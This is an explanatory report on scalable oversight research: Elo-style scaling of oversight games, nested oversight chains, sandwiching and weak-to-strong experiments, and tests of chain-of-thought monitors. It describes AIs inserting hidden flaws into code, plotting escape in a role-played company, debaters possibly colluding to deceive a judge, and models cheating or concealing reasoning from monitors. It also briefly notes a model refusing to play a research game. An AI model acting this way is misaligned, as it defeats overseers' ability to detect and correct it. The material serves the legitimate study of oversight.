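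A model below some minimum level of general capability can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. A toddler who doesn't know the rules of chess will lose every game, and so will a slightly cleverer toddler. Above the minimum, skill rises with general capability. Eventually the player can't improve any further, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. If g is the general rating, the rating in the game is

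E(g) = E₁ when g is at most g₁,

E(g) = E₁ + m(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂,

E(g) = E₂ when g is at least g₂.

The slope m is the number of points a model gains in the game for each additional point of general capability. The researchers chose a straight line for the rising part to keep the analysis simple, but they acknowledge that the real relationship may be curved.

Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever reaches 21 wins. They asked language models to write programs that play the game, then ran the programs against each other. The resulting ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general capability, and levelled off once the models found the best strategy. A player who starts by saying "1" and then brings each pair of turns up to five will reach 6, 11, 16 and 21 whatever the opponent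 does, so extra intelligence doesn't help a model that has found this strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because the Arena ratings of general capability could reflect what people like as well as intelligence.

The slopes matter more than the difference in general capability. Suppose an overseer and an AI would have equal ratings in some game if both had a general rating of 1,000, but the AI is always 200 general points above its overseer. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the AI's is 0.5, an overseer at 1,000 faces an AI that is 100 points ahead in the game, and wins 36% of the time. After both gain 400 general points, the overseer is 100 points ahead in the game and wins 64% of the time.

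With the slopes swapped, the overseer's chance of winning starts at 24% and falls to 9%, although the general gap stays at 200. A rule that allowed AIs to be at most 200 general points above their overseers would become stricter than necessary with the original slopes and increasingly dangerous with the swapped ones. If the AI's slope were zero, the result would depend only on the overseer's general capability.

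Where the lines start also matters, because a game can favour one side even when both players have the same general capability. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts ahead and has a steeper slope than the AI.

### The four games

The researchers then measured these slopes in four games, using 14 models that ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

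In the party game Mafia, a group tries to find a liar through conversation. Five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to work out which player secretly belongs to the Mafia. More capable models were better in both roles, but the overseers' skill rose faster with capability. The researchers didn't vary the number of players or mix models of different ability among the villagers, and either change might alter how fast skill rises in each role.

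In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer is a judge who decides which one is right. The researchers took 20 questions from each of four standard sets. If a question was about a passage of text, the judge couldn't see the passage. On three of the sets, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. On the fourth, BoolQ, capability made little difference for judges or debaters. Engels and colleagues expected more capable debaters to do no better because the game is adversarial. A better argument for the wrong answer is presumably countered by a better argument for the right one. This would no longer hold if the debaters worked together to deceive the judge, which the researchers say advanced AIs might do.

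In the game Backdoor Code, an AI alters a computer program so that it still passes its ordinary tests but gives a wrong output for one particular input. To detect the flaw, the overseer reviews the program five times and takes a majority vote. Both sides improved with general capability, and in this game the AI's skill rose faster. But the overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest AIs won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers.

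The AI's slope in this game is steep mainly because more capable models were more likely to produce an alteration that worked at all. A working alteration was no more likely to escape the overseer if a stronger model had written it. The slope therefore measures mostly programming ability rather than skill at hiding flaws, and it should flatten once models almost always produce something that works. The test was also easy for the overseers because they saw only altered programs. An overseer that flagged everything would have won every game, although it would be useless in a real company.

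Wargames is a role-playing exercise about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that wants to escape, another plays the overseer that has to contain it, and a third, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates and decides who has won after five simulated months. Each pair of models played 50 times. The overseer's skill rose with general capability, while the AI's stayed mostly constant. The researchers' post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, gives a slightly different account, in which both sides improve but the AI does so more slowly.

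Engels and colleagues changed the rules of Wargames to see whether stronger AIs would then do better, but the changes made little difference. The researchers suggest that the AIs may have tried similar approaches whatever their capability. The narrator, which was the same model throughout, may also have been unable to tell a very good plan from a fairly good one. In either case, the flat line reflects skill at a written exercise, and an AI that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out.

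### Nested oversight

When a single overseer is too weak, a company could use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Engels and colleagues divide the general gap between the first overseer and the final AI into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply together each step's chance of success.

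If both slopes are 1, the calculation is short. Let Δ be the general gap and D the capability gap between the first overseer and the final AI. An AI with the same general capability as its overseer is then D − Δ points ahead of it in the game (or behind, if this is negative). At each step the AI has a further advantage of Δ/n because it is one step more capable, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

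P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − Δ + Δ/n)/400))]ⁿ.

For a general gap of 400, the formula gives these results:

| Capability gap D | Overseer's lead over an equally capable AI | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| 0 | 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 400 | 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

When D is 0, the game favours overseers, who have a 400-point lead over AIs of equal general capability. With a single step, the AI's extra 400 points of general capability cancel this lead, so the chance of success is 50%. With two steps, each overseer faces an AI only 200 points more capable than itself, so the overseer keeps half of its lead and wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 57.7%. A third step raises the chance at each step to 82%, but the overall chance falls because there is another step that could fail.

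When D is 400, overseers have no lead over equally capable AIs, and any AI more capable than its overseer is ahead. Splitting the gap into two steps raises the chance of success at each step from 9% to 24%, but both steps must succeed, and the chance of that is only 5.8% (0.24 × 0.24). Using more, smaller steps doesn't help because the chance at each step stays below 50%, so a chain of ten steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

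One step is the best choice for any general gap when D = Δ. If x = 10^(Δ/400), one step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x) and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x^(1/n))ⁿ. The second denominator expands to 1 + x plus other positive terms, so it is always larger than the first, and the chain is less likely to succeed.

In games that favour overseers very strongly, Engels and colleagues show that the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 points of general capability. Extra steps help only while more capable overseers are also better at overseeing, so there is no reason to use a chain if the first overseer has already reached the upper flat part of its curve.

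Under the formula, doubling the general gap Δ to 800 while D stays at 0 counterintuitively raises the best chain's success rate from about 58% to 88%. Keeping D fixed while Δ grows means switching to a game in which overseers have a bigger lead over equally capable AIs, which makes the early steps easy. A company can't get this benefit by building a more capable AI, since within one game the AI's rating usually rises with its general capability.

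Engels and colleagues applied the same method to the slopes they had measured in the four games. For a general gap of 400 and the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance of success | Best number of steps as the general gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Two in a middle range, otherwise one |
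| Wargames | 9.4% | Rises |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. In the other games, an overseer that acts at random almost never wins, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

The Wargames result shows that a favourable slope doesn't guarantee successful oversight. The overseer's skill rose faster than the AI's there and more slowly in Backdoor Code, yet the estimated success rates are almost the same. The slope determines how quickly overseers catch up as models improve, but the chance of success also depends on how far behind they start. When the two slopes differ, that chance also depends on the first overseer's general capability, so these percentages could change even if the gap stayed at 400 points.

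### Limits of the estimates

The general ratings of the models in the study ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the researchers extended the fitted lines to reach a gap of 400, assuming that skill would keep rising along them without levelling off. Their post extrapolates even further, saying that success rates fall to almost zero at a general gap of about 1,000, although in the paper Debate settles near 50%. The researchers ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, well before Astra and the other models of 2026.

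The number of games also limits how small a risk the tests can detect. An overseer that loses 6% of its games would still win all 50 games against one opponent nearly 5% of the time. Fifty games therefore can't show that an overseer is reliable enough for a 1% threshold, let alone a limit like the one for aircraft.

Chatbot Arena is a questionable measure of general capability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) warns that benchmarks become easier to distort as they become more important, and Engels and colleagues cite it when they call the ratings imperfect. The site now presents its text ranking as a guide to everyday chat, and it still ranks some older models above newer ones. On 22 November 2026, it placed a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o 101st and the later GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 113th (Arena, 2026). If the ratings partly measure how pleasant a model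 is to talk to, then the slopes partly reflect how oversight skill changes with pleasantness rather than with general capability.

The Arena scale can also change over time. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from a new kind of comparison. It also corrected for two biases in those votes, one of which favoured whichever model appeared on the left. The difference between ChatGPT-4o's 1,377 points in the study and the top model's 1,527 in November 2026 would therefore be a misleading measure of progress.

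Researchers could repeat the analysis with another general scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of language models. This would change the slopes and the meaning of a general gap of 400, but not the capability gap, which comes from the results of the oversight games. A company setting a threshold for two existing systems can use the capability gap directly and needs the general scale only for forecasts.

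The researchers prompted the models to play adversaries. They would have preferred to train models to act against their overseers, but they couldn't retrain many of the models, which were proprietary. A model with a lasting hidden goal might be more skilled than one following an instruction, or might behave quite differently. The researchers left out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play Wargames so often.

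They also treated the steps of a chain as independent and warned that real steps might not be. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies how AIs can learn from answers assembled from several parts, shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of ten parts is wrong on 10% of problems. If they all fail on the same problems, 90% of the combined answers are correct, but if no two fail on the same problem, none of the combined answers are correct.

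In the chain with D = 0, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time. Both succeed in 52% to 76% of cases, so two steps beat the single step's 50% however their failures overlap. With D = 400, both succeed in 0% to 24% of cases, so two steps could beat the single step's 9.1% if they tended to succeed in the same circumstances. The conclusion that extra steps hurt in this game therefore depends on assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently.

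A more basic problem is that winning one of the games doesn't produce a trusted overseer. In nested oversight, the stronger AI becomes a trusted overseer for the next step after the weaker one has overseen it successfully. In the games, the overseer wins by identifying the liar, finding the flaw or preventing the escape. A company that caught a misaligned AI this way would still have to retrain it or build another, then establish that the result was trustworthy, and none of the four games tests this. Soares raised the same difficulty about an AI overseer as capable as the AI it watches.

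A chain of overseers can also lose information. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers a series of supervisors who each see only what the previous one passes on. If the first supervisor gives the same verdict on a true answer and an invented one, no later supervisor can tell them apart, however capable it is. The limit disappears if later supervisors receive further evidence, such as a record of the sources an AI consulted. It would apply to a manager who reads only one AI's summary of another AI's report, but not to a chain in which each overseer examines the next AI directly.

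Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games will eventually yield an estimate of the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who according to an apocryphal story estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They also show how repetition adds to the risk. If a company repeats a chain that fails 6% of the time, and failure is permanent, its chance of still being in control falls to about half after 11 repetitions.

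PC Gamer reported that Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, had estimated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose a threat to humanity. The failure rates in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames at a gap of 400 are also close to 90%, but they can't support an estimate like his because they are estimates of q, only one of the three factors in the formula for risk.

### One gap or several?

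The closest studies from 2026 extend parts of this work but do not repeat the four games. Several give further reasons to doubt that one number could describe the gap for every kind of oversight.

*SocialGym* (2026) rates language models on social games, both overall and by skill. The deception ratings put 43 of 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ratings. In negotiation, nine models were within 27 points of each other, so the best of them would have only about a 54% chance of beating the worst. Small models did relatively badly in games with hidden roles. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was rated 102 points lower in those games than in games where players have complete information. The gap between two systems could therefore be large in one kind of oversight and small in another, though the skill categories overlap, so their ratings aren't independent measurements.

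In debate, the kind of overseer may matter as well as its general capability. With the same debater, human judges corrected their judgments but weaker AI judges did not (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Task accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a debater, according to the study, because a debater may have to argue persuasively for a claim it knows is false. An Elo rating from the debates would include this skill, but a general capability score might not.

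A gap in the AI's favour can even help the overseer if the more capable AI works as a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of a weaker judge with stronger debaters on programming and logic problems. In each debate, one AI proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate improved on consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case to the judge, only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held in three pairings, where the improvement was statistically significant. In the other two, judges checked far less once a critic joined in, and debate made no difference.

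The oversight procedure can also change the result while the two systems stay the same. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses debate to train a model, letting the model reply to its critic raised accuracy under a deliberately weakened judge almost to the level reached with a normal judge and no reply. Preliminary experiments with a normal judge found no such benefit, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable gain from rebuttals. An extra turn uses more computing power, so a rating should state how much the overseer had. Some failures have little to do with capability, such as when monitors in *The Oversight Gap* (2026) failed to use information available to them.

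Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, takes a similar approach to a different quantity, the effort needed to keep a model's rate of misbehaviour below a fixed limit. For each risk r, he assumes that this effort grows as

B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r),

where N is the model's size or capability and a_r sets the starting level. If the exponent α_r is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, and if it is above 1, it grows faster. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, Canale found an exponent of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky statements about how the model would behave. His estimate for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 0.89, but this was too uncertain to say whether larger models make the problem easier to manage.

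These exponents play a similar role to the slopes in the oversight games and also differ from one risk to another. Canale also proves that forecasts from small models can be too optimistic when the total effort is a sum of several such terms. Suppose the total is 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5. The first term is a hundred times larger than the second at N = 1, hiding it almost completely, but the second is a hundred times larger than the first at N = 10,000. If oversight has components that behave like this, a line fitted to models of modest capability could miss the component that eventually matters most. Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to the most advanced models.

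*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a way to limit risk without first measuring the gap. It combines techniques that make an AI act cautiously with conformal methods, which use a sample of earlier cases to set a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate. Such guarantees generally hold only while new cases resemble the earlier ones. A more capable AI that behaves in new ways could invalidate the cut-off, and the developer would then have to recalibrate it.

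## What do sandwiching experiments measure?

In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then judge the result. The overseers are people, whereas the oversight games set AIs against each other. The experiment measures how close an oversight method brings non-experts to the standard of experts. It works only for tasks on which experts still outperform the model. Most of the models in these experiments were not trying to deceive anyone.

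### The original design

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment based on her proposal the following year. They illustrate it with her example of medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had memorised far more medical research than any one doctor, but also outdated research and ill-informed social media posts. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They could, for instance, ask it the same question in many ways and accept only answers it gave consistently and supported with plausible evidence.

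The non-experts are well-meaning but lack some skill or knowledge needed to check the model's work unaided. The model has most or all of that knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. The experts could oversee the model without help, but they take no part until the non-experts have finished.

Bowman and colleagues describe an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts then compare it with a model they have carefully aligned themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers use this comparison to improve the oversight method, and non-experts try again. Finally, the researchers assess whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful its failures would be.

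The non-experts' decision to stop is part of the test. If a model were more capable than any expert, nobody could tell the non-experts that they had stopped too early, so the method has to work on the first attempt. The experts must stay out of the inner loop for the same reason. If their answers entered it, the model might improve for reasons unrelated to the non-experts' supervision.

### The 2022 experiment

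Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice exams for school pupils, students and professionals, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Most educated adults can answer its questions if they read the whole story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers allowed only five minutes.

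Ten people took part, five for each set. They answered 100 questions with the help of a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic, then another 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation if they suspected an answer was made up. The table shows how often each person or group chose the right answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
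| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Group vote without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Group vote with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best result on its own, so they weren't just copying its answers. Some asked it for separate facts before showing it the whole question. Others asked whether each possible answer was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could check against the text. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

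The participants were less good at knowing when they were right. On MMLU, the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. A company that needed its overseers to be wrong less than 1% of the time could not have relied on these participants, even when they were most confident.

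The researchers relaxed the original design in several ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or inspect its internal activity. The researchers used answer keys instead of experts, so they did not measure how well an expert would have supervised the same model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which let participants see which ways of questioning worked. Participants probably learned few answers this way, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But the feedback meant they no longer had to judge for themselves whether their method was reliable.

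Finally, the researchers excluded one person from each group who scored far above the others without help, at 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Those two weren't really non-experts, since they did better alone than the model. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to notice when the assistant didn't help.

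### The share of the gap recovered

A single number can summarise such an experiment:

share recovered = (assisted score − unassisted score) / (expert score − unassisted score).

If non-experts score 50 alone and 65 with help, and experts score 80, the method has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, or 50%. A share of 0% means the help made no difference, and 100% means the non-experts did as well as the experts. The share is negative if the help lowered the non-experts' score.

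For individual participants in the 2022 experiment, the share is about 55% on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. With group votes, it rises to 83% on QuALITY but falls to 50% on MMLU. The MMLU share falls because voting improved the unassisted score even more than the assisted score, which left less for the assistant to add.

The result also depends on the expert score, and the 90% for MMLU is only a guess at how well a committee of experts would do. If a real committee scored 85%, the individual share would be 65% instead of 55%.

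Recovering a positive share of the gap doesn't prove that anyone has overseen the model, either. A person who copied the model's best answers without checking them would have recovered about 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY. To find out what the overseer contributes, researchers have to compare the assisted score with the model's own score.

### Weak models as supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a similar measure in experiments at OpenAI with no human participants. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it made. They then trained a much stronger model on these labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out the best it could do. Their measure is

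performance gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak model's score).

The formula has the same form as the one for sandwiching, and Burns and colleagues note that the two set-ups are similar. But its upper limit is the strong model's own best performance instead of a human expert's. It also measures what a model learns from poor supervision, whereas Bowman and colleagues measured how well people judge with a model's help. A strong model that copied its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, would score zero.

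The strong models almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest strong models often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was above 40% when the two models were close in size and near zero with the smallest supervisors. It was usually only about 10% for predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. This is the most worrying result because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

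Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the typical share on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models. In chess, they got better results with a chain of models, each labelling examples for the next larger one. This is a training version of nested oversight, and it helped where a small gap was much easier to cross than a large one. The chain made little difference on the language questions and none in predicting people's preferences.

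The researchers warn that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than the strong models in these experiments imitate the mistakes of weak ones. The strong models had also been trained on many examples of human-level work beforehand, so the weak labels may only have brought out what they had already learned. No such examples would exist for work beyond human ability.

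Later studies show that the measure can mislead. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of distorted image, which makes the share of the gap recovered negative in those cases. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure is invalid if the weak model beats the strong one trained on correct answers. Even when the measure is valid, a small gap can make a trivial gain look large. For example, if the top score is 80, a rise from 79.0 to 79.5 recovers 50% of the gap.

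### Overseeing software requirements

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to people who ask an AI to build a website. These people know roughly what they want, but they may not be able to describe it in enough detail or check a large program afterwards. In their method, an AI divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about each one before anyone writes code. The user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know", and the AI revises the remaining questions to fit the answers. At the end, a model writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

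The researchers prepared 37 target documents based on real websites and divided each into separate requirements. A document's score is the fraction of these requirements that it meets. They compared their method with coding tools that asked no questions and with ordinary conversation:

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
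| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, which is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation. Ordinary conversation did worse than asking no questions. The gain would be 31% if the document's five sections counted equally, instead of its individual requirements. For Claude, the method was only about two percentage points better than asking no questions.

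How much of the gap between ordinary conversation and an expert the method recovered is unknown, because no expert tried to guide the same models. The 54% figure does not measure this. If an expert could achieve a perfect score of 1, the method would have recovered about 30% of the gap for Gemini, 34% for GPT-5 and 12% for Claude. If an expert could reach only 0.8, these shares would be higher.

Most of the users were simulated by DeepSeek-R1, a language model playing a non-expert who had the target document in mind. Another model judged the results. In a check of 272 cases, human annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68% of the time. One real non-expert also used the system for ten projects, and the documents improved as this person answered more questions.

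Zhou and colleagues then trained the AI that asks the questions. Rewarding it for avoiding "don't care" answers raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 wrote the documents. This reward requires feedback only from the simulated non-expert. Adding rewards based on the target document raised the score to 0.659, but those rewards use the expert's standard in training, which the original sandwiching design does not allow.

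The study is better evidence about how well people communicate what they want than about catching misconduct. A model could follow a perfect requirements document and still hide a flaw in the program. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents, and in the model's own assessment the score rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with their method. They leave supervising the code itself to future work.

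### Weak models as critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested whether a weak model could help a stronger one by criticising its answers. The strong model answered a question, the weak model commented, and the strong model revised its answer. A critic doesn't need to know the right answer, since it may be enough to point out a missing condition or suggest a special case to check.

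This raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% for single answers to hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. The weak model alone scored 40% on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but its comments raised the strong model's score on them from 71.7% to 75%, a difference of two problems.

The improvements look larger in results where the strong model gets 16 attempts at each question and succeeds if any of them is right. On the science questions, criticism raised this success rate from 83.8% to 90.4%. But the increase is of little use to an overseer who can't tell which of the 16 answers is right.

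Some of the benefit may also come from giving the strong model a second try. Jin and colleagues reused bad criticism, choosing where possible comments that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On the instruction test, the strong model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts 88.0% of the time with bad criticism, compared with 77.8% without criticism and 90.8% with ordinary criticism. On the science questions, bad criticism gave no benefit, so the content of the comments mattered there.

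The researchers also trained strong models to answer as if they had received useful criticism. The average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction test and from 38.2% to 42.7% on science questions not used in training. These were the highest scores reached during training, and by the end the science score had fallen to 39.3%.

The training also relied on correct answers, since Jin and colleagues kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was right. A weak critic can spare the overseer from solving the problem, but this method still requires someone to know the solution.

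### What the method can show

Sandwiching experiments measure oversight on the task itself. They show directly how far non-experts fall short and how much a method helps them, whereas Engels and colleagues had to relate general ratings to skill at oversight.

Researchers can also change the overseer while keeping the model fixed. Bowman and colleagues did this by combining several people's answers through voting, which raised accuracy on QuALITY from 77% to 86% with the same assistant. They could also have allowed ten minutes instead of five to measure the effect of extra time. Such comparisons fit the relative view of danger well, and experiments with deliberately weakened overseers can test it more directly.

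But an overseer-relative threshold limits the rate of missed misconduct, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. The nearest equivalent in the 2022 experiment would be how often participants accepted a false claim from the assistant. Bowman and colleagues report that this sometimes happened, particularly when the claim sounded confident and the participant knew little about the subject, but their accuracy figures don't show how often.

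*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) comes closer by using two separate error rates, one for how often a check passes a false claim and one for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are at most 5% and 10%, a false claim gets through one round of checking at most 15% of the time. A company could compare that figure with the maximum it allows, and use the separate rates to tell whether to improve the check or train the person.

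Honest mistakes may be easier to catch than deliberate deception. The assistant in the 2022 experiment was trained to be helpful and readily corrected itself when participants pointed out an error. A deceptive model could keep its story consistent or put its false claims where people are least likely to check.

Consultancy experiments get closer to this problem by assigning the single adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews these experiments and reports that judges were less accurate with one adviser than in debates between two. When the advisers were human, many errors arose because the advisers hid the relevant evidence. Bowman and colleagues consider debate a good fit for sandwiching for a related reason, since it requires even a normally helpful model to argue for something false.

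These results also describe methods that companies may not use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production. So even if a method recovers a large share of the gap in an experiment, a company's actual overseers may do worse.

### When no expert knows more than the model

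Without experts who are more capable than the model, the formula has no top score. Calculating the other two scores also requires someone who knows the right answers. Without those answers, if people change their minds on 30 of 100 questions after talking to a model, nobody can tell whether it corrected 30 mistakes or caused them. Burns and colleagues face the same problem and acknowledge that correct labels won't be available for tasks that people can't evaluate.

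Some tasks have substitutes for experts. Researchers can wait to see whether a forecast comes true, and software can check a formal mathematical proof. Giving the experts more time or information than the non-experts, as Bowman and colleagues did with the stories, also lets researchers keep using sandwiching as models improve. But this works only while that advantage makes the experts better than the model.

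Experts may also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI is scheming. Dividing a hard question into smaller ones is a common oversight method, but some of the smaller questions may still be matters of judgement. The share of the gap that non-experts recover then depends on whose judgement the researchers use. If, by one panel's standard, non-experts improve from 50 to 65 and an expert scores 80, the non-experts have recovered half the gap. All three scores could be different by another panel's standard.

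Bowman and colleagues hope that repeated experiments will eventually produce a method reliable enough to use without experts. Researchers would test it in many fields, with non-experts of different abilities, before trusting it with a model that nobody could check. The case for trusting it would be stronger if the share stayed high as the gap widened. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, when the strong model grew and the supervisor stayed the same, the share fell in chess but rose on the language questions. A method's success just below the level of the best experts is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work far above that level, even without the sudden change that Soares predicts.

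## What do tests of monitors measure?

Tests of monitors measure how accurately a monitor can tell, from limited information, what an AI model has done. They can show how often a monitor misses misconduct, which the accuracy figures from sandwiching experiments don't. But a monitor's score depends on the model it watches and on the test, as well as on its own skill. In 2026, an unchanged monitor scored lower when it watched a new model.

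### Information and the ability to read it

Many of these tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Melody Guan and other OpenAI researchers that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The agent is the model being monitored, and the property might be whether it cheated or just whether it used a particular hint. Monitorability therefore depends on what the agent's output reveals and how well the monitor can read it.

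Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitoring can fail because the relevant information is missing from the output or because it is in a form the monitor doesn't understand. If a model mentions in dense technical shorthand that it copied an answer, a strong monitor may catch what a weak one would miss, but a stronger monitor won't help if the chain of thought never mentions the copying.

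A chain of thought can also leave things out and still be monitorable. An agent doing long multiplication might skip the step 2 × 2 = 4 because it has memorized the answer, and a monitor that has also memorized it can still follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues therefore don't require a chain of thought to be faithful, that is, to describe the agent's reasoning accurately. They consider faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

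*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. Its scores still come from a particular monitor, however, and it describes a higher score as better monitorability with respect to that monitor. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues that supports the two-sided definition. Reasoning summaries and fuller traces helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct, but how much they helped varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether it could see the original prompt. A monitorability score for a model alone is therefore incomplete in the same way as an absolute danger threshold, because both leave out the overseer.

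### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the agent did. OpenAI's 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments, establish this in three ways.

An intervention test changes one thing in an agent's task and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, researchers could ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times and, in half of the runs, add a hint that the answer is B. If the model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% of runs with it, the hint accounts for at least 50 of every 70 B answers in the hinted runs, provided it never steers the model away from B. The monitor reads each chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer.

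Nobody can tell which B answers the hint caused, because the model would have given some of them anyway. A monitor therefore gets full marks for detection if it flags at least five-sevenths of the B answers in the runs with the hint. It could in principle flag the wrong five-sevenths and still get full marks.

A process test uses a task that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of three theorems. Human experts list these methods in advance. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of that method in the chain of thought. These tests measure detection but not false alarms. To count false alarms, researchers need cases in which the model used none of the methods, and a wrong answer doesn't reliably identify one, since the model may have chosen the right theorem and then made an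 arithmetic mistake.

In an outcome-property test, researchers check a property of a model's finished work and test whether the monitor can predict it. In a harmless example, a model plans a holiday for a user with a budget of $1,000. Anyone can add up the prices to see whether the plan is within budget, but the monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning. OpenAI's tests of this kind mostly concern misconduct, such as cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

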